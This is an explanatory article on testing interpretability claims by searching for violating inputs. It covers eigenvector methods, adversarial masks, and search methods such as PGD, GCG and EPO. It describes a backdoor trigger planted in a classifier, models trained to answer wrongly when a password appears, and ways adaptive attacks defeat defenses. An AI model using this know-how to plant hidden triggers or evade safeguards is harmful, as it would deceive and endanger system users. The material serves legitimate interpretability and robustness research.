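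Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the challenge with a mixture of methods that needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for. The eigenvector method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "True" and "False" scores. They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture, while the other eigenvalues were close to 0.

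Because the overlap is squared, a single pattern can detect both the picture and its complement. Suppose the entries of a pattern v add up to 0, so v·1 = 0. If t is the target picture, the overlap with its complement is v·(1 − t) = −v·t. Squaring removes the minus sign, so both images give the same high value. An image that mixes the two activates the pattern less.

The network also needed biases to compare the similarity with a threshold. The remaining small eigenvectors appeared to sharpen the decision on the training images, and they disappeared when Pearce and colleagues used stronger regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. One would look to these small eigenvectors for a violation of the claim that the network computes similarity to this picture.

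This is good evidence that the eigenvectors can reveal a true mechanism rather than just an attractive picture. But the case was favorable, because the rule treats an image and its complement alike, which a squared overlap does well, and because the solution was already public when Pearce and colleagues ran the test.

### Building a mask that activates one pattern

A researcher can also use the decomposition to design an image change without running the network. Pearce and colleagues built *adversarial masks*, fixed patterns of pixel changes that they added to digit images to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The obvious way to push the classifier toward "3" is to add the top eigenvector for 3.

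That doesn't isolate the pattern, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. The eigenvectors of one digit are perpendicular to each other because they come from one symmetric matrix, but each digit has its own matrix, so eigenvectors of different digits need not be perpendicular. A 3 and an 8 share several strokes, for example, so their patterns might well have much in common.

Suppose the pattern for 3 is v₁ = (1, 0) and the pattern for 8 is v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their overlap is v₁·v₂ = 0.6. Adding v₁ to a blank image gives an overlap of 1 with the pattern for 3, but also 0.6 with the pattern for 8. If the eigenvalues are equal, the score for 8 rises 0.6² = 0.36 times as much as the score for 3.

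A better mask m has an overlap of 1 with v₁ and 0 with v₂. The condition m·v₁ = 1 makes its first entry 1. If the second entry is b, then m·v₂ = 0 means 0.6 + 0.8b = 0, so b = −0.75 and the mask is (1, −0.75). Adding this mask to a blank image activates the pattern for 3 as much as v₁ did and leaves the pattern for 8 at 0.

The *pseudoinverse*, which generalizes the matrix inverse to tables that aren't square, does this for many patterns at once. Applied to a table of patterns, it returns one mask for each. If no pattern in the table is a combination of the others, each mask has an overlap of 1 with its own pattern and 0 with the others, and is the shortest mask that meets these conditions.

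The mask (1, −0.75) isolates v₁, but its length is 1.25, so it is 25% longer than v₁ for the same effect on v₁. It also points about 37 degrees away from v₁. With many overlapping patterns to avoid, the mask can look nothing like the pattern it activates.

On an image that isn't blank, the mask's effect depends on the image's existing overlap c with the pattern. Adding s times the mask changes the squared overlap from c² to (c + s)². With c = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it rises from 0.25 to 1. With c = −0.5 and the same s, it falls from 0.25 to 0, so the mask lowers the activation it was meant to raise. The mask raises the activation on that second image only when s exceeds 1. A fixed mask can therefore work on nearly all images if it is strong enough, but a weak one may have the opposite effect on some digits.

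### What the masks did to the digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues computed the masks from the top 10 positive eigenvectors. They tested the masks on a classifier trained on images with added random noise (standard deviation 0.15), which should make it harder to fool. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled each mask's pixels, which keeps the mask's size and pixel values but destroys the arrangement. They averaged the results over the masks for the top three eigenvectors.

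The masks lowered the classifier's accuracy considerably more than the shuffled versions did. The classifier also mistook more images for the digit the masks were supposed to imitate. The second result matters more because many kinds of damage could lower accuracy, whereas the calculation predicted errors toward a particular digit. In the published example, the eigenvector for 3 looks like a 3, but the mask computed from it does not.

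In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues used a classifier trained without noise. Its eigenvectors had large values at scattered pixels near the border, where the training images are nearly always blank. They made masks that changed only the outer pixels, those active in fewer than 1% of the images. These masks also did more damage than the random baseline.

Reading the weights helps most at the image border, because even a very large set of ordinary test digits would contain almost no information about how the classifier handles it. The weights there are as easy to read as anywhere else. The classifier still overfitted the edges when Pearce and colleagues tried the standard remedies of shifting, rotating and blurring the training images, and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) didn't help either. Dense random noise did remove the border patterns. In the earlier paper,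 where Pearce and colleagues added noise at each layer, accuracy on held-out digits also rose slightly, from 98.05% to 98.34%.

The experiments confirm that these directions cause the output. A researcher reads a direction from the weights, predicts the error that shifting images along it will produce, and then observes that error. If the direction merely correlated with 3s in the data, there would be no reason to expect the predicted error.

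However, the shuffled baseline is fairly weak, because a shuffled mask looks like random noise and the first classifier was trained specifically to tolerate random noise. Comparing the masks with smooth patterns of the same size, or with masks built from the wrong eigenvectors, would be more informative. Comparing them with the best mask an optimizer finds would also show how much of the classifier's vulnerability the eigenvectors account for. A better mask may well exist, because the pseudoinverse controls only the patterns in its table, so the mask can still activate negative patterns or smaller positive ones.

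The masks can refute a label such as "detects a 3" if they activate the pattern strongly and nobody can see a 3 in the altered image. They don't refute the exact formula, which predicts their effect. Pearce and colleagues measured the classifier's answers rather than asking people what they saw, so their experiment is stronger evidence that the masks change those answers than that the labels are wrong. Still, a mask that looks nothing like a 3 and pushes answers toward "3" is strong evidence that an image doesn't have to resemble the digit to be classified as one.

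### Why several layers are harder

Stacking two bilinear layers gives a formula with products of four inputs, and each additional layer doubles that number, so ten layers give products of 1,024 inputs. The formula remains exact, but eigenvectors no longer solve the search problem, because they give the maximum only for products of two inputs.

The worst input of a deep network can be a combination of patterns that doesn't appear in the list for any single output of an earlier layer. For example, suppose the first layer of a small network outputs x₁² and x₂², and the second multiplies these two numbers together and then by 4. The patterns for the first layer's outputs are the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final output is 0 at both. The largest output for an input of length 1 is 1, at (0.71, 0.71), which is neither pattern.

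*Weight-based Decomposition*, by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, decomposes such a network one layer at a time. It starts with a digit's score, finds the eigenvectors of the last layer, and treats each as an output direction for the layer before. The resulting tree is still equivalent to the network. With 300 eigenvectors at each step, a two-layer network has 90,000 first-layer patterns per digit, and a three-layer network would have 27 million.

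In the researchers' two-layer digit classifier, most digits had only one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer, which made the tree readable. For the digit 6, sharp lines typical of a 6 count toward the answer, while vague 6-like shapes count against it. They hypothesize that the classifier uses this to reject digits that only roughly resemble a 6. Finding the input that most strongly violates this hypothesis would require a search, because no eigenvector of the whole network gives that input.

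Truncation errors also grow from layer to layer. Suppose the first layer's shortened formula is off by 0.1 in some direction, and the next layer has an eigenvalue of 4 in that direction. If the correct value there is 1, the next layer should output 4 × 1² = 4 but instead outputs 4 × 1.1² = 4.84, so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.84. A bound that assumes the worst at every layer is still valid, but after a few layers it may be too loose to be useful.

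Later work has made deep bilinear networks easier to analyze but has not solved this problem. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) designed a deep network that trains like an ordinary one but can be unfolded into a tree of linear operations. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used this kind of structure to compare entire networks. They compute a similarity score between −1 and 1 from the weights alone, working layer by layer to avoid writing out the enormous full formula. A score of exactly 1 means the two networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive scaling factor.

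They tested the score on a classifier for photographed house numbers. During training they inserted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that any image with a small black diamond in the corner is a 9. It worked on 96% of attacked images, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how well each method distinguished the network before the backdoor from the network after it, using a separation score where higher is better. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, and comparing the new weight-based similarity scored 0.24. Looking only at the weights responsible for the answer 9 raised this to 0.43. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored highest, at 0.62, but requires knowing about the diamond.

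The change was therefore visible in the weights, even though it barely showed on clean data. The diamond itself was not visible in the weights, and the method needed an earlier copy of the network for comparison. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they show which components are responsible.

Unless the score is exactly 1, it also measures average agreement over random Gaussian inputs. Suppose a network with 784 inputs and its simplified model differ only by the term (v·x)², where v has length 1. This mismatch averages 1 on random inputs, but it reaches 784 on an input of typical length that points along v. Random inputs in high dimensions rarely point that way, so a nearly perfect score can coexist with a very large worst-case mismatch.

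These exact methods still cannot be applied to most deployed language models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that layers with a nonlinear gate have no equivalent formula.

 According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, anyone who wants a bilinear layer in a language model therefore has to train it from scratch.

It seems possible to convert an existing language model to bilinear layers with little increase in loss. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the gates of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 120 million tokens of extra training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with its gates intact.

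Another approach is to keep a nonlinear gate, but one that leaves the weights readable. Bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than standard ones, so *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes such a gate and reports performance on par with the standard gates. But any such gate changes the formula, so the largest dropped eigenvalue no longer gives the exact worst-case error.

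Converting a model has a similar drawback. The bilinear TinyLlama is a different network from the original, even if the two perform almost equally well on ordinary text. An input that violates a claim about the converted model is worth trying on the original, but it refutes a claim about the original only if it violates that claim too.

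## Searching for violating inputs when no formula gives them

For most networks, no simple calculation on the weights gives the input that most violates a claim, so researchers have to search. They start from some input, measure the violation score m(x), and change the input to raise the score. To choose the change, they usually use the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which lists how fast the score rises as each input number increases. The software that trains networks can compute this gradient while the weights stay fixed.

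### Projected gradient ascent

The standard search is *projected gradient ascent*. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made it a common test for image classifiers. It begins at a random input in the domain D. At each step it computes the gradient, moves the input a short distance in a direction that raises the score, and, if the input has left D, moves it back to the nearest point inside:

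*xₜ₊₁ = Proj_D(xₜ + α · sign(∇m(xₜ)))*

Here α is the step size, "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and Proj_D returns the input to the domain. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, Proj_D sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. After a fixed number of steps, the search restarts from another random input, and the researcher keeps the highest score from all the runs.

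Using only the gradient's sign gives the steepest direction when the domain limits each input number separately. If the domain instead limits the length of the whole input, the steepest direction is the gradient scaled to length 1, which follows from the general formula in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose part of a network takes two pixels and outputs 2x₁ + ReLU(3x₂ − x₁ − 1). A researcher drops the second term and claims that the output is always within 1 of 2x₁. The violation score is then the dropped term. With α = 0.25, a run might go like this:

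| Step | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.85) | 1.3 |
| 2 | (0, 1), projected from (0, 1.1) | 2 |

The slope is −1 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The first step produces a counterexample, because 1.3 is above the tolerance of 1. The second step reaches the highest score in the domain, after which projection cancels any further movement.

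The same search can't move from (0.5, 0.2), because the ReLU is off there and the score and its gradient are both 0. Half of all possible starting points have this problem. Restarts fix it with little extra compute, since ten random starts would all get stuck only about once in a thousand tries.

A search can also stop at a *local maximum*, where the mismatch is larger than at nearby points but not the largest overall. For the three-input bilinear layer with eigenvalues 4, 1 and −0.5, the shortened formula's largest mismatch on inputs of length 1 is 1, at (0, 1, 0). But about 39% of random starts lead to (0, 0, 1) or its mirror image, where the mismatch is 0.5 and every small move lowers it. If the tolerance is 0.5, those runs don't find a counterexample.

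On image classifiers, restarts tend to reach similar results. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* checked 100,000 restarts and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Many tests use far fewer. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used three random starts of 20 steps, each step a quarter of the largest allowed pixel change. Similar results are only mildly reassuring, though, because in the two-pixel example every run that starts in the flat half gives a score of 0.

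### Searching over text

Text needs another method because tokens are discrete. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Gradient ascent can change those numbers, but the result usually matches no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, note that rounding to the nearest real token can leave very little activation. Trying every single-token replacement is too slow, because a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 of them with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the model would have to run on each one.

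*Greedy coordinate search*, usually called greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, uses gradients only to shortlist token replacements. It represents each token as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, so looking up an embedding becomes a multiplication, which has a gradient. One backward pass through the model then estimates how much the score would change if each possible token were substituted at each position. The search draws a few dozen replacements from the most promising tokens, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the prompt with the best actual score.

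The exact scores are needed because a gradient estimates the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found in *ADAPT* that the swaps that raised the score were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of the shortlist, although the top ranks contained more than their share of the largest gains.

GCG usually produces gibberish. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization*, or EPO, which Thompson and colleagues introduced, extends it by trading activation against fluency. For a prompt t, it maximizes

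*f(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy of the tokens in t)*

where f(t) is the activation. The cross-entropy of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it, so unlikely text costs more. The weight λ sets the price.

The best λ varies from feature to feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt by gradient-guided swaps, then selects the best of all 256 variants for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population, which helps it leave local maxima. A run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

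Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), introduced in 2024, was the first method to optimize fluent prompts for a language model's internal features. Thompson and colleagues used it on Pythia-12B and found that a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" also responds strongly to "exmaple" and "example f.ie.". At a typical level of fluency, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than anything in 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

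Across 60 runs that differed only in their random start, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. This variation is the most important result for testing claims, because a researcher who ran the search once could have missed most of what the neuron does.

Newer methods keep the same loop but explore more widely. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) added two variants of EPO. One uses GPT-4o to rewrite the current prompts every 50 rounds. The other freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and uses a second model to fill in the rest.

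ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, builds its starting prompts from tokens the model considers likely. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps sampled from the model's own predictions, and keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace all the other candidates. It reached higher activations than GCG on 70% of 486 sparse autoencoder features, and than EPO on 79%.

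Whether GCG or EPO is better depends partly on the domain. EPO did better on 92% of features when Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with fluency typical of human text. Cardoso and colleagues counted any prompt and found that GCG did better on 63%, helped by a setup that gave it six independent attempts. A fluency penalty acts as a soft limit on the domain. A weight-derived claim with no stated restriction covers gibberish too, so a search for its counterexamples can omit the penalty. The penalty doesn't seem to help the optimizer, since Cardoso and colleagues found that increasing it made GCG reach lower activations.

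### Searching without gradients

Random sampling works with any score and can't get stuck in local optima, but it is poor at finding rare inputs. If one input in a million violates a claim, 10,000 random samples have about a 1% chance of including one. Random sampling is mainly useful as a baseline that other search methods should outperform.

An evolutionary search keeps the best inputs found so far, alters them, scores the results and repeats. EPO uses gradients to choose the alterations, but they can also be random or come from a language model's predictions. Beam search, a related method, builds a prompt by adding likely tokens and keeping the highest-scoring versions at each length. Beam search and the gradient-free versions of evolutionary search need only the score, so they still work when the score has jumps or comes from a system with no usable gradient, such as another company's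 model used to detect a concept. In tests by Cardoso and colleagues, beam search did slightly better than GCG in the model's last layers and worse in the early ones.

*Dataset mining* runs the network over a large collection of ordinary inputs and keeps those with the highest violation scores. A single pass can test thousands of claims, whereas an optimizer must be run separately for each one.

Thompson and colleagues compared 1,024 random prompts, 100 million tokens of existing text, and EPO on each of 350 random directions in Pythia-12B's activations. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest values. When they kept only EPO's reasonably fluent prompts, the existing text reached slightly higher values. Searching existing text may therefore work as well as optimization for testing a claim about ordinary text, but it is likely to miss the worst inputs for a claim about all inputs.

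### How a search misses a counterexample

Most of the evidence on failed searches comes from studies of *defenses*, image classifiers that researchers modified to resist adversarial inputs. These studies measure wrong classifications rather than violations of mechanism claims, but they use the same optimizers, which fail for the same reasons.

*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradients don't lead toward the inputs that break it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced it to operations with jumps or numerical errors, randomness inside the network, and very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode.

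One defense replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide a search. The designers' own search left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forward but computed the gradient as if each jump from 0 to 1 were a smooth ramp. With the same limit on pixel changes, their search reduced accuracy to 0%.

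Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers so confident that limited numerical precision rounded their gradients to zero. A modified loss solved the problem.

Searches for inputs that violate mechanism claims should often hit flat regions, because many components are off on most inputs. In the two-pixel example, the researcher can avoid this problem by maximizing 3x₂ − x₁ − 1, the value before the ReLU, which has the same slope everywhere. The search then reaches (0, 1) from every starting point, and the researcher computes the original score there to confirm the violation.

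Another defense kept only the k largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that its loss was a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50% to 0.16% for a version trained on adversarial inputs. Some sparse autoencoders use the same top-k rule, so a search on their features may need similar smoothing.

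The search objective can be flat over text inputs in a way that smoothing doesn't fix. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then used EPO to search for the password by raising the probability of wrong answers. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered a two- or three-token password. Part of a password has no effect, so swapping in a correct token doesn't raise that probability unless it completes the password.

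Even a perfect optimizer can miss a counterexample if the score it maximizes doesn't match the claim being tested. Suppose a researcher claims that a unit's activation stays below 5 unless a curve is present, and searches for the image that maximizes the activation minus 2 times a curve detector's output. An image with a clear curve has an activation of 10 and a detector output of 1, so it scores 8. An image without a curve has an activation of 6 and a detector output of 0, so it scores 6. The search returns the first image, although only the second violates the claim. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 5 lowers the first image's score to 5, so the search returns the second image instead.

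Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in many evaluations of defenses. In one case, a detector rejected images whose classification scores responded unusually to added noise. The usual search produced images that the classifier got wrong with extremely high confidence, and that confidence led the detector to reject them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and they averaged over the noise. The detector then caught none of the altered images, although its designers had reported that it caught 71%.

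Some searches stop too early. The original evaluation of the top-k defense used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. According to Tramèr and colleagues, repeating a search can often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more.

The search domain can also be too narrow to include any counterexamples. If the two-pixel search allowed only x₂ ≤ 0.5, the score could never exceed 0.5, and the search would correctly find no counterexample in that domain even though the original claim is false. In text, a fixed prompt length or a fluency limit can unintentionally exclude counterexamples in the same way.

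Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a search is failing: widening the domain doesn't lead to more violations, random sampling finds violations that gradient-based search misses, or a single large step does better than many small ones. These checks take little effort, but a search can pass all of them and still be too weak.

### Why the search has to fit the claim

In security research, an *adaptive attack* is one that someone designs after studying how a particular defense works. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a major conference in 2018 depended on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined. Nearly all of the designers had by then tried adaptive attacks themselves, often by reusing one that had worked on an earlier defense. *On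 Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image. A standard package of attacks left it with 62% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues made an easier copy of the classifier by replacing the step that combines the predictions with a plain average. They searched for images that fooled the copy and tried them on the real classifier. When the search also averaged over the noise and ran for more steps, accuracy fell to 11%. The original evidence for robustness included gradients that looked meaningful to people, which turned out to be a poor sign of it.

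*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake in research on defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. The defenses looked safe against fixed attacks and settings, but simple adaptations of those attacks recovered much more of the data.

Some defenses withstand attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested classifiers that first compress and reconstruct the image. One failed under adapted attacks, but others that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. Training on adversarial inputs has also held up in practice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), although it scales poorly and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

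*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could adapt attacks to real defenses, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued nobody could automate. The agents broke 13% of the defenses with one model and 21% with a stronger one. Those figures are from early 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

Researchers rarely design a network to hide violations of a mechanism claim, so masking should be less severe than in defenses that rely on masking. But the person who proposes a claim often also runs the search, and has the same reason as a defense's designer to stop when the search finds nothing. A search adapted to a weight-derived claim would start from what the claim leaves out, for instance by looking for inputs that activate the dropped terms.

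### What to report

A reader can judge a search only if the report states:

- the violation score and tolerance, and any different quantity that the optimizer maximized
- the domain, including limits on pixel values, prompt length or fluency
- the optimizer, its step size or number of candidates, and how it chose starting points
- the number of steps and restarts, with the spread of final scores as well as the best one
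- the result of running the same search on a claim known to be false

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed the last check for defenses in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They retrain only a classifier's final layer, so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial version within the allowed distance. Then they run the original search unchanged. The search fails the check if it finds adversarial versions for fewer than 95% of the images.

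The original searches failed for 11 of 13 published defenses. One search found only 4% of the planted cases. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in its code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The search then found all of the planted cases, and the accuracy of the real defense fell from 60% to 1% or less.

The planted cases must be hard enough to find, so Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about the same number of tries. If random search does nearly as well, passing the check means little. In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

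To test the search on a mechanism claim, a researcher could add a term to the simplified model that pushes the error past the tolerance in a small part of the domain, then see whether the search finds a violating input there. The added term should pass through the same kind of nonlinearity as the real terms, or the violation will be too easy to find. Bilinear layers allow another check. For these layers, the eigenvectors give the exact worst input of a fixed length, so the search should reach the same score as that input.

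Reported counterexamples need checking too. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than the defense allowed. The defense's designer found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final inputs to a file and testing them against the original defense with a separate program. For a mechanism claim, that program would check that each input is in the domain and recompute its violation score.

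## Building adversarial examples as evidence of understanding

A search can find an input that breaks a network without showing why it breaks. Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to use it to construct an input that will make the network fail, and to write down the expected failure before running the network. Pearce and colleagues did roughly this when they computed masks for their digit classifier from its weights. Some researchers treat success at this task as a criterion for whether an explanation reflects real understanding.

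### The case for the criterion

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, point out that it is easy to come up with an interpretation of a network and much harder to show that the interpretation gives a useful understanding of it.

Suppose a researcher sees dogs in the images that most activate a neuron and concludes that the neuron detects dogs. Showing it more photographs of dogs mostly repeats the observation that suggested the label. It is riskier to predict that pasting a dog's nose onto a particular image of a sofa will make the network classify the image as a dog. The network's output determines whether the prediction is correct, however plausible the researcher finds the label. Most small changes to an image don't change its classification, so the prediction would be unlikely to succeed if the explanation were false.

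There is also a practical reason. A network can have a flaw that no available test data reveals, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger. More testing on the same kind of data won't expose the flaw, but an explanation that lets someone derive the trigger would.

### Pasting one picture into another

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration. An activation atlas is a map of pictures, each showing a combination of neurons that an image classifier commonly uses. A person can see from the atlas why adding a picture of a baseball can switch a classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The atlas is made from activations on a dataset, so it shows what the classifier does with common combinations and may omit rare ones.

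Casper and colleagues call it a *copy/paste attack* when someone inserts one natural image into another and causes an unexpected wrong answer. The test is demanding because the pasted object must be natural. When an optimizer chooses every pixel, an inconspicuous pattern may cause the wrong answer, regardless of what the picture seems to show. An ordinary photograph of a baseball is much less likely to contain such a pattern by chance.

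In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described neurons using concepts joined with "and", "or" and "not", and used the descriptions to design copy/paste attacks. Casper and colleagues note that this method did not let Mu and Andreas choose which wrong answer to aim for.

The following year, researchers at OpenAI reported that some neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggests that writing the wrong word on an object could fool the model. When they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. These *typographic attacks* require only pen and paper, and they follow from a claim about how the model represents concepts. However, the researchers based that claim on the neurons' responses to images, not on their weights.

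### Bees, flies and traffic lights

Casper and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to find such weaknesses. Ordinary adversarial changes look like noise, so people learn little from them. Casper and colleagues instead optimized the internal activations of a network that generates realistic images, so that the result would look like something a person could describe.

In the simplest version, the generator produces a square patch covering one-sixteenth of an image. The optimizer adjusts the patch to make the classifier ResNet50 assign the image to a chosen wrong class. It averages over many source images, positions and distortions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph. A penalty discourages fine-grained patterns. Optional penalties also make the patch look realistic and resemble a definite object other than the target, because a patch that gets an image classified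 as a fly by showing a fly would reveal nothing.

Casper and colleagues printed the best 10 of the 100 resulting patches and photographed each beside nine household objects. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong class each patch targeted was 31%. Pasting a small natural photograph of the target class into digital images gave an average confidence of only 0.24%.

Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colored circles, so the researchers hypothesized that it treats a bee together with colorful balls as a fly. They then tested this with an ordinary object instead of an optimized patch. In the published example, pasting a traffic light into a photograph changed the classifier's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

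The effect depended on the rest of the image. When the optimizer started from photographs of traffic lights instead of bees, the patches that led to "fly" looked different, so "colored circles mean fly" would have been too simple a description.

This is better evidence than the patches alone, because a person had to understand the error well enough to reproduce it with something else. Still, the researchers generally tried up to ten natural pictures for each attack, and the published examples are the six images, out of 50, on which the wrong answer gained the most confidence. They call their evaluation a proof of concept. The hypothesis also covers only which features the classifier associates with which answer, not the weights that create the association.

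### Two circuits in GPT-2

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit for this task by running the model on many such prompts and replacing internal activations. According to their account, the circuit detects which name has appeared twice and suppresses it, leaving the other name.

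This mechanism is weak when an extra sentence mentions Mary again, because both names are then duplicates and the circuit has less to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues built such prompts, and the model chose the wrong name far more often. In control prompts, where the extra sentence repeated John instead, the model made hardly any errors, so the extra length alone did not cause the failures. This test does not show whether the circuit matches the full model on its worst inputs, which is harder to establish.

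García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on the same model but began the search for failures with an optimizer. The model's task was to complete acronyms, such as writing "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". They replaced activations and found three attention heads that matter most for the third letter. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

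They then used gradients to search single-token nouns for third words that the model would get wrong. After collecting 1,000 failures, they compared the first letters of these words with those in the original dataset. Words starting with A were about six times more likely to appear among the failures, and words starting with S about three times. On both the A and S words, one of the three heads, 10.10, pushed the model toward the letter Q.

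This helps find the part of the model that goes wrong. The researchers learned about the problem from the search and then located it in the model. They didn't predict it from the mechanism, since nothing in the description "copies the capital letter" suggests trouble with A and S, let alone a preference for Q.

### Computing attacks from overlapping features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) is the closest match to a weight-derived claim. It studies the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The score for a class is the overlap between its row and the incoming activations, so the row is the feature direction for that class. These features need neither a sparse autoencoder to find them nor a person to label them. When classes outnumber dimensions, the rows are in superposition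 and interfere with each other.

In their simplest task, the input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one for each class, and the right answer is the group with the largest total. A network of two linear layers compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. The researchers can recompute the right answer after any change to the input by comparing the group totals. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes while the right answer stays the same.

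Let W be the first layer's table of weights and wⱼ the last layer's row for class j. A change δ in the input moves the compressed activations by Wδ. The score for class k therefore rises, relative to the score for class j, by

*(wₖ − wⱼ)·(Wδ) = δ·Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)*

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is the overlap between δ and a fixed list of numbers. For a δ of limited length, this overlap is largest when δ points in the same direction as that list, so the best attack is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). Anyone can compute it from the weights without running the network.

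A made-up example shows how interference arises. Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each class has one input number. The scores for the first two classes are then x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. On the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly outputs class 1.

To push the answer toward class 2, the formula lowers x₁ and x₄ and raises x₂ and x₃, all by the same amount. A change of 0.03 gives (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07), with scores of 0.44 and 0.46. The network now answers class 2, although x₁ is still the largest. Half of the shift comes from x₃ and x₄, which should not affect a choice between classes 1 and 2.

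Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks the formula predicts with those that projected gradient ascent found. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was 0.00.

These figures are less impressive than they look. In a linear network, the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a search that follows gradients could hardly have found anything very different. Their other experiments had more room to fail:

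- When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.
- With two dimensions throughout, accuracy under attacks of a fixed size fell from 100% with two classes to 56% with eight.
- When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes left its inputs alone, as the formula implies.

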